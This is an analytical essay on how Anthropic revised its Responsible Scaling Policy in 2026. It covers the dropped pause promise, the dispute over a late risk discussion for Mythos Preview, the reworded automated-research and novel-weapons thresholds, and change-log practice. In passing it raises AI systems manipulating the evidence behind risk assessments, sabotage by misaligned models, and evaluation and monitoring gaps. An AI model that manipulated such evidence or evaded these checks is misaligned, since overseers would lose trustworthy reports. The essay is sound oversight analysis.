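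Calling the policy empty goes too far. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for weapons-related requests, because the ASL-3 standard made many busy teams work together on a goal they might otherwise have neglected. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards and has kept them.

A promise like this can still influence a company if breaking it is expensive. If breaking it would cost Anthropic the equivalent of $1 billion in lost trust, Anthropic would keep it when the safeguards cost $200 million but break it when a long pause cost $20 billion. The promise would therefore fail when keeping it is most expensive, and for a pause those cases are probably also the most dangerous. In this example, the objection applies to the pause but not to the policy as a whole.

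Karnofsky answered that he had never seen a voluntary pause by one company as a main goal of such policies. He had wanted them to push companies to prepare and to give regulators something to copy. The Carnegie Endowment primer partly supports him, since it suggested escape clauses. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. People who relied on that impression have a fair grievance even if the policy's text always allowed a change.

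Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive. They say Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and then used the exception for rivals' behavior, or dropped it and explained why. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than leaving promises in place that the company won't follow.

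They worry that the second option would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little to the risk. Version 3.0 doesn't remove that temptation, because it still lets Anthropic go ahead with a dangerous model partly on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous too. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic has to describe the competition and its own lobbying for regulation, and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. These are real checks, but none of them requires Anthropic to wait.

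Candor is a good reason to drop a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept, but it doesn't determine what should replace it. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have committed to minimum spending on safety, or to board approval before releasing models above some level of ability. They also fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments but not the Risk Reports.

The Risk Reports have already been useful. METR reviewed the first one and found that Anthropic had overstated the result of its staff survey. In April 2026, Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. In July it relaxed a related check, and now has to share fully unredacted reports with at least 200 employees rather than all staff with regular clearance.

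In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It already had that freedom, as any company does. The old policy had gone further by giving outsiders grounds to say that Anthropic owed them a pause.

### The Mythos Preview dispute

The new duties soon led to a dispute of their own. Under version 3.0, when Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published such a discussion on 7 April 2026. It was giving the model to a group of large technology companies and other partners, which would use it to find flaws in important software, and to more than 40 additional organizations. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks.

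The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argued that Anthropic had probably published late. Whether it did depends on the definition of public deployment, which Anthropic hadn't given.

| Meaning of "publicly deploy" | Was the discussion late? |
|---|---|
| Anyone outside Anthropic has access | Yes, by several weeks |
| Anthropic announces the model and widens access to selected organizations | No |
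| Ordinary members of the public can use the model | No, because Anthropic didn't yet owe one |

The post's author saw no principled reason to count the 40 additional organizations but not the earlier partners, whose software runs on much of the internet. A commenter on the post preferred the last meaning in the table, which is probably the most natural. But Anthropic had cited this rule in its system card for Mythos Preview as a reason for publishing. The commenter suggested that somebody might have copied the paragraph from an earlier card or written it when Anthropic still planned a general release. Another commenter was tired of this kind of defense and thought Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it didn't want people to hold it to them.

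A second rule gave Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion after determining that a model it used internally could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published the discussion for Mythos Preview 42 days after first using the model internally, but version 3.0 set no deadline for making the determination. If Anthropic made the determination on or after 8 March, it published on time. It also described the risk of harmful behavior by the model as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not count as significant. The post's author thought the evidence for a breach of this rule was unclear.

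Delaying one document by a few weeks probably did little harm. The author cared more about whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist, because the company will have to make much harder judgments under similar pressure.

### What Anthropic changed afterward

On 26 May, Anthropic released version 3.3, which "refines" the rules on updates about individual models, according to its change log. The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July.

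| Part of the rule | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an update on a released model | Anthropic "publicly" deploys it | The same |
| What Anthropic compares a released model with | Models in the latest Risk Report | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analyzed, including in system cards |
| Which risks count for an internal model | Those at any of the four thresholds | Sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research |
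| What Anthropic compares an internal model with | Its public models | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analyzed |
| When the 30 days begin for an internal model | When Anthropic determines that the model qualifies | The same |

For the partners' early access, the May revision neither clarified the old wording nor served as a retroactive cure, which would have changed the wording so that earlier conduct appeared to comply. "Publicly deploy" was already in version 3.0, so Anthropic didn't add it to excuse the early access, but it still hasn't defined the phrase. Mythos Preview would also have met the new comparison, because Anthropic called it significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its previous Risk Report. If giving partners access counted as public deployment, Anthropic would have published late under either wording.

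The revision did loosen the rule in other ways. Anthropic can now release a model without a separate update if it is only slightly stronger than one whose risks a system card has already covered, even if it is far stronger than anything in the latest Risk Report. This avoids repetition, and Anthropic can't use a series of small improvements to avoid the rule forever, because it has to keep comparing new models with the last ones it analyzed publicly. The revision also removed weapons risks from the rule on internal models, which more clearly weakens it. That makes some sense if outsiders can't use those models, though an employee could misuse one or a thief could steal it.

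Anthropic could settle the original dispute by defining public deployment and requiring staff to decide whether a model qualifies before they start using it internally. The post recommended both changes in April. Neither is in the July text, so the same disagreement could arise the next time Anthropic gives a model to partners first.

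## The repeated rewording of Anthropic's automated research threshold

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay a model apply only once the model has reached the threshold for automated research, so the definition of that threshold affects when they apply. Anthropic has reworded the definition three times since March 2025. Every version addresses the worry that AI systems could take over the work of improving AI, with each better system speeding up the development of the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

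### Four wordings in sixteen months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had two research thresholds, and the 2026 versions have one.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | Rate of progress used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025, lower threshold | A model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | None |
| 2.1, March 2025, higher threshold | "Dramatic acceleration": two years' growth in effective compute within one year, observed or projected | The average from early 2018 to early 2024 |
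| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
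| 3.4, July 2026 | The same two routes, but progress must be double both comparison rates | The expected rate without AI, and the fastest extended rate before AI contributed significantly |

Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold in February 2026, two weeks after writing that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. The staff-replacement route it added in April is far more demanding, because a model must be able to replace everyone, including the most senior scientists. But it applies as soon as models could do this, even if they have not yet sped anything up.

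### What depends on the definition

In its February rewrite, Anthropic dropped the requirement for ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop theft by governments. Less therefore depends on the April and July wordings than on the 2025 ones.

They still control something. Anthropic plans to have finished four projects by the time a model crosses:

- ambitious research into protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers
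- complete logs of its critical AI development, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models
- systematic tests of its models' goals and habits, including examination of their internal workings
- an in-house team that finds more jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty program put together.

After reading Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, Mowshowitz thought the company was not close to completing all of these, and that they wouldn't be enough even if it did.

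Crossing the threshold would also make outside review of some Risk Reports compulsory, and the two promises to delay could then apply. The promise for when Anthropic is clearly ahead could conceivably have applied in August, when Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted an analyst who described the company as "essentially in the lead". The Risk Report had just disclosed Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic was using internally and had no plans to release. But OpenAI was preparing Astra, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up.

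### The April clarification

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly multiple. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example in which developers use three times as much computing power each year and better algorithms contribute another factor of three, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double that rate, developers would achieve two years' scale-up in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

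In version 2.1, Anthropic had published an estimate of about 35-fold a year, which it got by multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements after initial training. The factor of 3 was an informal guess. Doubling the overall rate would fit two years of growth into one, giving roughly 1,200-fold a year, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

Version 3.0 left these figures out, and readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to either AI's overall abilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the former.

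The second reading would be much easier to satisfy. In the ninefold example, researchers who became twice as productive might at best double the pace of algorithmic progress, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year. If computing power still grew threefold, total progress would be 27-fold a year, which is one and a half times the old rate (27 = 9^1.5) and well short of 81-fold.

Anthropic therefore chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to trigger, but it had good grounds. Its 2025 definition already referred to the effective compute of the world's most capable model and didn't mention researchers' productivity. That wording was a year old by April 2026, so Anthropic couldn't have invented it then as an excuse.

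The same update contained a larger change that Anthropic didn't explain. Until then, progress had been compared with a fixed period in the past. Version 3.1 instead compared it with an estimate of how fast AI would be progressing without AI's help. On its website, Anthropic called the update minor and mentioned only the clarification. In the policy's change log, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold but didn't list them.

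### The case that July's wording decides

Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI began to help was ninefold a year. Later, the easy discoveries run out, or new data centers take longer to build, and without AI the pace would fall to threefold a year. AI makes up the difference, so Anthropic still observes ninefold progress.

AI has doubled the rate of progress, from 3-fold to 9-fold (9 = 3²). That pace passes the April test, and the model crosses the threshold if it is also plausible that automation is largely responsible and could lead to further acceleration. Under the July wording, the model hasn't crossed the threshold, because progress is only as fast as it was before and would have to reach 81-fold (9²).

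The table applies the pace tests from three versions of the threshold to this case and three others. It assumes throughout that the old trend was ninefold a year and that the other conditions for crossing the threshold are met.

| Progress without AI | Progress observed | Effect of AI on the rate | Version 2.1 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 81-fold | Doubled | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
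| 3-fold | 9-fold | Doubled | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | Tripled | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 27-fold | 81-fold | Up by a third | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |

In the last row, the main cause is something other than AI, such as a surge in computing power. Version 2.1 would have counted this case because its detailed definition didn't depend on the cause. The April wording excluded it but added the two cases in the middle rows. Anthropic's July wording excluded all three.

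The July revision only made the threshold harder to cross, since any result that crosses it under version 3.4 would also have crossed it under version 3.1. Anthropic also made the condition about the future stricter. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead to" greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that the trend seem "likely to lead to" it.

Anthropic's reason, given in the July change log, was that if AI's help is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, there could be a strong argument that progress will continue at the same pace and not accelerate. The company wanted the threshold to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which it admitted had proven difficult to define.

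This reason concerns the threat, and it would hold whatever the next model scored. Anthropic also described the case it was excluding, so a reader of the log can see what the change does without comparing the old and new texts. It did not do this for many of its earlier loosenings.

### Whether a steady pace is reassuring

The stated reason covers less than the change does. Anthropic wrote about progress that is constant or slowing, but in the third row of the table progress is half again as fast as it has ever been, AI has tripled the rate, and the pace test still fails. A wording that matched the reason would have required the overall rate to rise above the old one, without requiring it to double. (Anthropic can act on a doubling that it expects as well as one it observes, so it could still count the third row if it projected that the pace would keep rising.)

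A steady pace can also give no warning of a coming acceleration. If a chip shortage had cut progress without AI to threefold, that progress might return to ninefold when the shortage ended. If AI doubled the rate both during and after the shortage, total progress would jump from 9-fold to 81-fold. Anthropic would then cross the threshold within a year or so of finding nothing unusual. Under the April wording, it would have had to act during the shortage.

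METR raised a related difficulty in May, in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because its model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously before that point. AI systems might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyze the results, while people chose only the overall direction.

The pace test should in principle catch this, because it doesn't require full automation. But if the same systems were also offsetting a slowdown, neither route would apply. The pace would look normal, and the models couldn't replace the whole staff because people would still be choosing the research direction.

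That matters because there are dangers besides speed. In its recommendations for this threshold, Anthropic warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Both could be just as true if AI progress continued at a normal pace. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage by misaligned models covers some of the same danger, but it carries lighter duties.

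In versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4, Anthropic notes alongside the threshold that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding duties. One of these would suit a model that does most of the research at an ordinary pace better than the existing threshold does. In July, though, Anthropic removed that case from the existing threshold and didn't add a new threshold for it.

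### A rate nobody can observe

The best argument for the July change may be practical. Nobody can observe how fast AI would progress without AI, because no comparable company works without it, and small differences in the estimate determine the result. If observed progress is ninefold, an estimate of threefold progress without AI means that AI has exactly doubled the rate, while an estimate of fourfold means it has raised the rate by a factor of only about 1.6. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much.

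Asking staff won't settle the question. After running randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, METR doubts that people can judge the effect on their own work. It suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency over time, along with spending on research inputs. These figures would help separate AI's contribution from the effects of more staff and chips, but someone would still have to estimate what the same staff and chips would have achieved without AI.

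The comparison with a past rate is easier to check. Outsiders can estimate the past rate from public records, and Anthropic defines "extended" as at least three generations of models, so a single lucky jump can't raise the baseline. But this comparison can only show that a model has not crossed the threshold. If progress is less than double the old rate, Anthropic can stop there. If progress has doubled, Anthropic still has to estimate the rate without AI before it can find that the threshold has been crossed. The final step is then fairly easy, since it need only be "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the doubling.

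Anthropic itself also decides when AI's contribution became significant, and that decision can change the bar. Suppose progress was ninefold a year until coding assistants arrived, then 15-fold a year for three generations of models. If the assistants' help counts as significant, the bar is 81-fold. Otherwise, 15-fold becomes the fastest earlier rate, and the bar rises to 225-fold.

### What Anthropic found in August and September

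In the August Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production systems. According to a news report carried by Webull, the company found that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its speed. It rated the overall risk from automated research as low.

Anthropic was also less sure than before. The report describes its most concrete task-based tests as saturated because they "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. In September, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, this time in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card.

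One newer test still had some room. CoBench consists of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, and it measures how often a model can find the root cause. Mowshowitz gives these scores:

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's line for replacing its research staff | 85% |

The gap to the threshold is wide, but the scores make Model 2's lead over Mythos Preview look larger than it would on the full set. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which lowers that model's score.

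Anthropic measures the overall pace of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to Mowshowitz, the Opus models were on the long-run trend line and Mythos was several months ahead of it, a jump that Anthropic doesn't think AI caused. If "several" means four, and the whole lead built up within a year, Anthropic made 16 months' progress in 12, or 1.33 times the old rate. The jump alone therefore wouldn't have crossed even the 2025 threshold, which applied whatever the cause. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* also interprets the report as showing faster-than-linear growth, but not a doubling.

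Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile a graph so close to the old trend with Anthropic's belief that AI was speeding up progress by not quite a factor of two. He wondered whether progress was getting harder in other ways and AI was compensating, but said this felt like a stretch. If that explanation is correct, Anthropic's situation in the summer of 2026 resembled the case it had excluded on 8 July, a week before the report's coverage period ended.

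By Anthropic's account, its models were below the threshold under both wordings. Its finding that research was less than twice as fast as it would be without AI comes close to showing this for the April wording, though faster research isn't the same as faster progress. The July change therefore doesn't seem to have deferred any duty so far. But it leaves a much wider margin. Under the April wording, the company was approaching the threshold with less confidence in its measurements, while a pace near the old trend is only about half of what the July wording requires.

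That timing is awkward, but it has an innocent explanation. People preparing a report on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress are likely to ask what happens if the total rate hasn't changed, and Anthropic says the revision arose from issues that came up in discussion. Readers could apply both wordings themselves if each Risk Report gave Anthropic's estimate of the rate without AI, the observed rate, and the fastest earlier rate.

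The entry-level threshold from 2025 would have been much harder to rule out by August. Mowshowitz describes a substantial number of engineers saying that AI could entirely replace junior employees within several months. Version 2.1 put the burden of proof on Anthropic, and it's difficult to see how the company could have met it. The practical loss is probably small, because Anthropic already largely meets that threshold's requirements.

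In August, Anthropic described the threshold as a "potential early warning". It mainly has in mind the threat of an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If the ordinary pace is ninefold a year, doubling it (two years' progress in one) gives 81-fold, well below that range. But if the ordinary pace is 35-fold, as Anthropic estimated in 2025, doubling it gives about 1,200-fold, so the warning would come only after progress had entered the range.

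## The 2026 change to Anthropic's novel weapons threshold

On 26 May 2026, six weeks before the July change to its research threshold, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks later it released Claude Mythos 5, which it judged to be close to but below the new threshold. Anthropic's description of the model suggests that it would have crossed the old threshold.

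### Helping experts and replacing them

In the April version of its policy, Anthropic set the threshold at models that could "significantly help threat actors" create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Its example of a threat actor was a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The weapons had to be potentially far more damaging than COVID-19.

Since 26 May, Anthropic has counted a model as crossing the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that the company considers the main barrier to developing these weapons. A model does this if a well-resourced team could use it to do the whole job, from design to deployment, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

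According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programs, and "a small number" of specialists might mean hundreds. The baseline is fixed, like OpenAI's, at a world where the best available AI dates from 2023. The weapon now only has to threaten as much harm as COVID-19 caused.

The table applies both wordings to five imaginary models. The first four rows assume a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19.

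| What the model can do | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a team that already has a leading specialist much more likely to succeed | Could cross | Doesn't cross |
| Replaces the specialist at some stages of the work but not others | Could cross | Doesn't cross |
| Helps a team with planning and secrecy but adds nothing to the science | Could cross | Doesn't cross |
| Replaces the specialist throughout | Crosses | Crosses |
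| Replaces the specialist throughout, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Doesn't cross | Crosses |

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass, which isn't quite right because Anthropic also lowered the amount of damage that counts, as the last row shows. Few real models are likely to fit that row, though, because a model that could replace a leading specialist on one weapon would probably give significant help with a more damaging one, and so would cross the old threshold too. The first three rows probably describe many more models, since a model usually becomes a useful assistant well before it can replace anyone.

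### Revision or clarification

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it found to be below the threshold under the old wording |
| 26 May | Put the new wording into force |
| 28 May | Released Claude Opus 4.8, which it found to be below the new threshold |
| 9 June | Released Claude Mythos 5 and found it below the new threshold, but near the border |
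| 14 August | Published a Risk Report covering events up to 15 July, again with no finding that a model had crossed |

Anthropic described the change in two ways within two days. In the policy's change log, it wrote that the update "revises" the threshold to better track the threat. In the Opus 4.8 system card, it called the same update minor and described the new wording as "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold".

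Mowshowitz thought the log was right and the card wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on LessWrong, likewise calls the change a revision that raises the bar. The threshold's history supports this view. Its predecessor, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, also concerned help, in that case to moderately resourced state weapons programs. Anthropic had therefore worded the threshold in terms of help for 14 months, through a complete rewrite of the policy.

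Some evidence supports Anthropic's description of the change as a "clarification". Anthropic had cleared Mythos Preview because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. Those weaknesses matter more for replacing an expert than for helping one, so staff may already have been applying something like the new test in April. If they were, the description would be more honest, but Anthropic would also have been reading "significantly help" much more narrowly than most readers would.

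Anthropic printed the two wordings side by side in the Opus 4.8 card, which is better disclosure than it gave many of its earlier changes. It also said that its past arguments for a model being below the old threshold would apply to the new one. That would be expected if the threshold had become harder to cross, but a model below the new threshold isn't necessarily below the old one.

The gap made no difference for Opus 4.8 if Anthropic was right to judge it no more dangerous than Mythos Preview. The company relied on that comparison and ran no new trials with human participants. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions this decision, partly because the threshold had just changed and partly because Opus 4.8 had scored higher than Mythos Preview on two automated biology tests. The change of wording is a weak reason for new trials, since a model below the old threshold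 would almost certainly be below the new one. The test results are a better reason, although Anthropic said that neither showed a material increase in danger and that a grading software error had lowered Mythos Preview's score on one of the tests.

### The finding on Mythos 5

Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could not clear it by the same comparison. In the 9 June card, Anthropic wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

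That is very close to the threshold Anthropic had replaced two weeks earlier. "Significantly uplift" and "significantly help" mean much the same, and a well-resourced expert team is plainly a threat actor if it is trying to build such a weapon. The main open question is the scale of the damage, since Anthropic didn't say whether the help extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic could have argued that it did not, but in its conclusions on Mythos 5 it applied only the new wording, so outsiders have to judge for themselves whether the model crossed the old threshold. The fairest reading seems to be that it probably did.

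The decision was close even under the new wording. Anthropic wrote that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". One such area might have been enough under the old wording, but the new wording requires the model to get a team through the whole project.

### What the new wording improves

"Significantly help" has no numerical definition, and almost any strong model helps an expert with something. Anthropic already says its models can save specialists substantial time. If every new model crosses a threshold, no one can use it to tell which models need more protection.

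A model that replaces scarce experts may also be more dangerous than one that helps groups that already have them. Suppose five groups have the specialists they need, and each has a 2 percent chance of succeeding in a given year. A model that doubles their chances adds 0.1 expected attacks a year. Suppose another 50 groups lack only the specialist. A different model that gives each of them a 1 percent chance adds 0.5. If there were ten such groups instead of 50, the two models would be equally dangerous.

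The argument for the new wording therefore depends on how many groups are held back mainly by a lack of experts. Anthropic didn't estimate that number or cite evidence that expertise is the main barrier, either in the change log or in its explanation in the Opus 4.8 card. The claim is plausible and doesn't depend on any model's score, but readers have to take it largely on trust.

The new wording allows a clearer test. If a model can replace specialists, teams without a specialist should do about as well as teams with one when both have the model. Anthropic ran an exercise much like this with Mythos 5, using a beneficial task. Six biologists with doctorates each spent 16 hours with an expert in using AI models, planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists.

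Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic called this the strongest sign from any single evaluation that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold, so the new wording at least led it to take seriously a result it might have preferred not to find.

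However, every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The exercise was also small. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the best two of the six teams would both be generalists one time in five. The result fits with Mythos 5 having canceled out the specialists' advantage, but it can't establish that.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because reviewers found that it rarely produced truly new ideas and tended to go along with flawed plans. In a separate trial, five teams used it to construct catastrophic scenarios, and all of their plans had critical gaps. These reasons are sensible, but they rest on experts' impressions, and there is no obvious pass mark. Anthropic also acknowledged that it couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. The threshold's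 new wording is easier to test than the old one, but a company can still reach either conclusion about a model near the threshold.

### Protections without a crossing

Anthropic added safeguards although it had not found that the model crossed the threshold. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that block requests for advanced biology research and pass them to a weaker model. Vetted users with beneficial projects could apply for access to the biological abilities of Mythos 5 itself. The new wording did not change what Anthropic must do when a model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had already done much of this by adding the safeguards.

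The February rewrite had already removed the most burdensome duty that came with crossing the threshold, which weakens the suspicion that Anthropic moved the threshold to escape a duty. But a crossing would still have had consequences. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard it recommends to the whole industry, which here probably includes security against theft by states.

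Anthropic doesn't seem to meet that standard. In the Mythos 5 card, it conceded that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing its weights, though it said it had no evidence that states were prioritizing this. The admission would have been harder to overlook beside a statement that the model had crossed the threshold.

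The August Risk Report also showed that stated safeguards don't always operate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the gap in filtering lasted eleven months. The Risk Report covers events only up to 15 July, so at most about five weeks of the gap could have followed the release of Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to the news report carried by Webull.

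The same news report says that Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low but stressed that the uncertainty was substantial. Anthropic did not go as far as saying that its models could replace the scarce experts. By then the company was using the unreleased Model 2, which Mowshowitz describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The June finding was already near the threshold, so a stronger model in August had little room to improve without crossing it.

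### The routes it leaves out

The new wording excludes teams that already have the experts they need, which are arguably the most dangerous because they have the fewest obstacles left. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. It also warns that sophisticated actors can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A model like Mythos 5 would make a state program with its own specialists faster and more likely to succeed, but neither gain counts toward the new threshold.

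So Anthropic's safeguards address a wider threat than its threshold does. That is better than the reverse, but Anthropic could later narrow the safeguards without contradicting the threshold. Mowshowitz, who had harshly criticized the change in May, wrote in August that scarce expertise was a reasonable main scenario, though he still worried about considering only that one.

Anthropic could have kept "significantly help" as a lower threshold with light duties, such as a published assessment, and added the new wording as a higher threshold with heavier duties. Even if most strong models crossed the lower threshold, this would do little harm as long as its duties stayed light.

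The timing also counts against Anthropic. Mythos 5 was near the threshold, and its tests involved outside experts and independent graders, so at least some of them had probably begun by 26 May. If so, the people who approved the new wording could have known roughly how the model was doing. They may also have learned from the tests that "significantly help" was too vague to use. That would be an honest reason for the change, but also a reason to report what the old wording implied for Mythos 5. The release of Opus 4.8 two days after the change means little by itself, because Anthropic releases models so often and Opus 4.8 wasn't near the threshold.

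### An outside check on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic later found that a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, was also below the threshold. Independent reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model had probably not crossed it, but they were uneasy about how the company reached that conclusion.

Their main criticism was that it depended too heavily on slow, subjective evaluations by a small number of people. They thought fewer than ten experts might have been involved, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. A panel that small can easily miss a minority view. If one in five qualified experts would conclude that a model can replace a specialist, a panel of three has about a 51 percent chance of including none of them, compared with about 11 percent for a panel of ten.

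The new wording makes this problem worse. The best judges of whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist are world-leading specialists themselves, and according to Anthropic there may be only hundreds of them. Some won't have the time or permission to take part.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had understated the model's ability. People had up to three hours to analyze and design biological sequences, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens (small units of text). The reviewers estimated that people had received two to ten times the model's resources. They wanted Anthropic to give the model more resources or show how its score changed as its allowance grew. They were also concerned that the company had apparently developed no new automated tests for this threshold since late May.

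The reviewers objected most strongly to the lack of outside assessment. Anthropic had given third parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to study other risks, such as those from autonomous behavior, but had not disclosed doing so for chemical and biological risks. At a minimum, the reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see all the private data behind the decision and publish its conclusions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, had already done something similar for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

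Their agreement gives some independent support to Anthropic's answer under the new wording. It doesn't help with the earlier dispute, because they assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could replace scarce experts, not whether it could significantly help them.

### What both results would have shown

Anthropic could have reported its results under both wordings of the threshold in a few sentences. The table shows its published findings and what they imply under the wording it didn't apply.

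| Model | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not crossed | Not crossed, since Anthropic says its earlier arguments carry over |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not crossed, if it is no more dangerous than Mythos Preview | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Probably crossed | Not crossed, but near the border |

Anthropic published both wordings of the threshold for Opus 4.8, where they led to the same result. Its conclusions on Mythos 5 included only the new wording, though the two probably led to different results for that model. Anthropic could have said whether it believed Mythos 5 had crossed the old threshold. If not, it could have explained why, perhaps by arguing that the possible damage fell short of the old standard. If so, it could have explained why the old threshold was no longer worth acting on, and critics could have debated that explanation using a real model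 as the example, knowing that the change of wording had decided the result.

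## Change logs, legal duties to explain changes, and outside tracking

When Anthropic reworded its novel weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, it wrote in the policy's change log only that it was revising the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". To learn how the wording had changed, readers had to look for a system card or the marked-up copy of the policy on Anthropic's website.

### What a useful entry contains

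A useful change log entry would give the old and new text, the date, the reason, the evidence, the approver and the affected models. The two texts matter most because a reader can use them to check whether any test result would trigger a duty under the new wording but not under the old. Summaries are a poor substitute because Zhu found that developers' summaries often don't make it clear when a change weakens a policy.

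A change log often needs more than one date for each change. Suppose a developer proposes a change in January, tests a model in March and puts the change into force in April. The change will look like a reaction to the test unless the log also gives the date of the proposal.

Reasons and evidence are easy to confuse. Anthropic's reason for the May change was that scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons. Evidence for that claim might be a study of why past weapons programs failed.

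The entry should also name whoever approved the change and state whether they had seen any scores, as Evans recommended for clinical trials. Finally, it should list the models the developer was testing or using at the time, with each model's result under both wordings.

None of the three companies does all of this.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
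| Old and new text | Old versions online, with marked-up comparisons for four of the first seven revisions | A summary of changes in version 2, which readers can compare with the 2023 beta | A short summary, which readers can compare with earlier versions |
| Date | Effective date of each version | Publication date | Publication date |
| Reason | Usually, from a clause to a paragraph | For the main changes | Brief, for some changes |
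| Evidence | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely, though a later model report gives some |
| Approver | The board, under a standing rule | Company leadership, under a standing rule | Not named in its announcements |
| Affected models | Not in the log, but sometimes in system cards | None named | None named in its announcements |

Anthropic's log is the fullest, but it is uneven. In July 2026, the company listed five numbered changes and explained the larger ones at some length. The log covers February's complete rewrite in only two sentences, one of which refers readers to a separate post. For the April update, Anthropic listed three changes in the policy but only two on its website, which omitted a change to how the company uses employees' feedback on Risk Reports.

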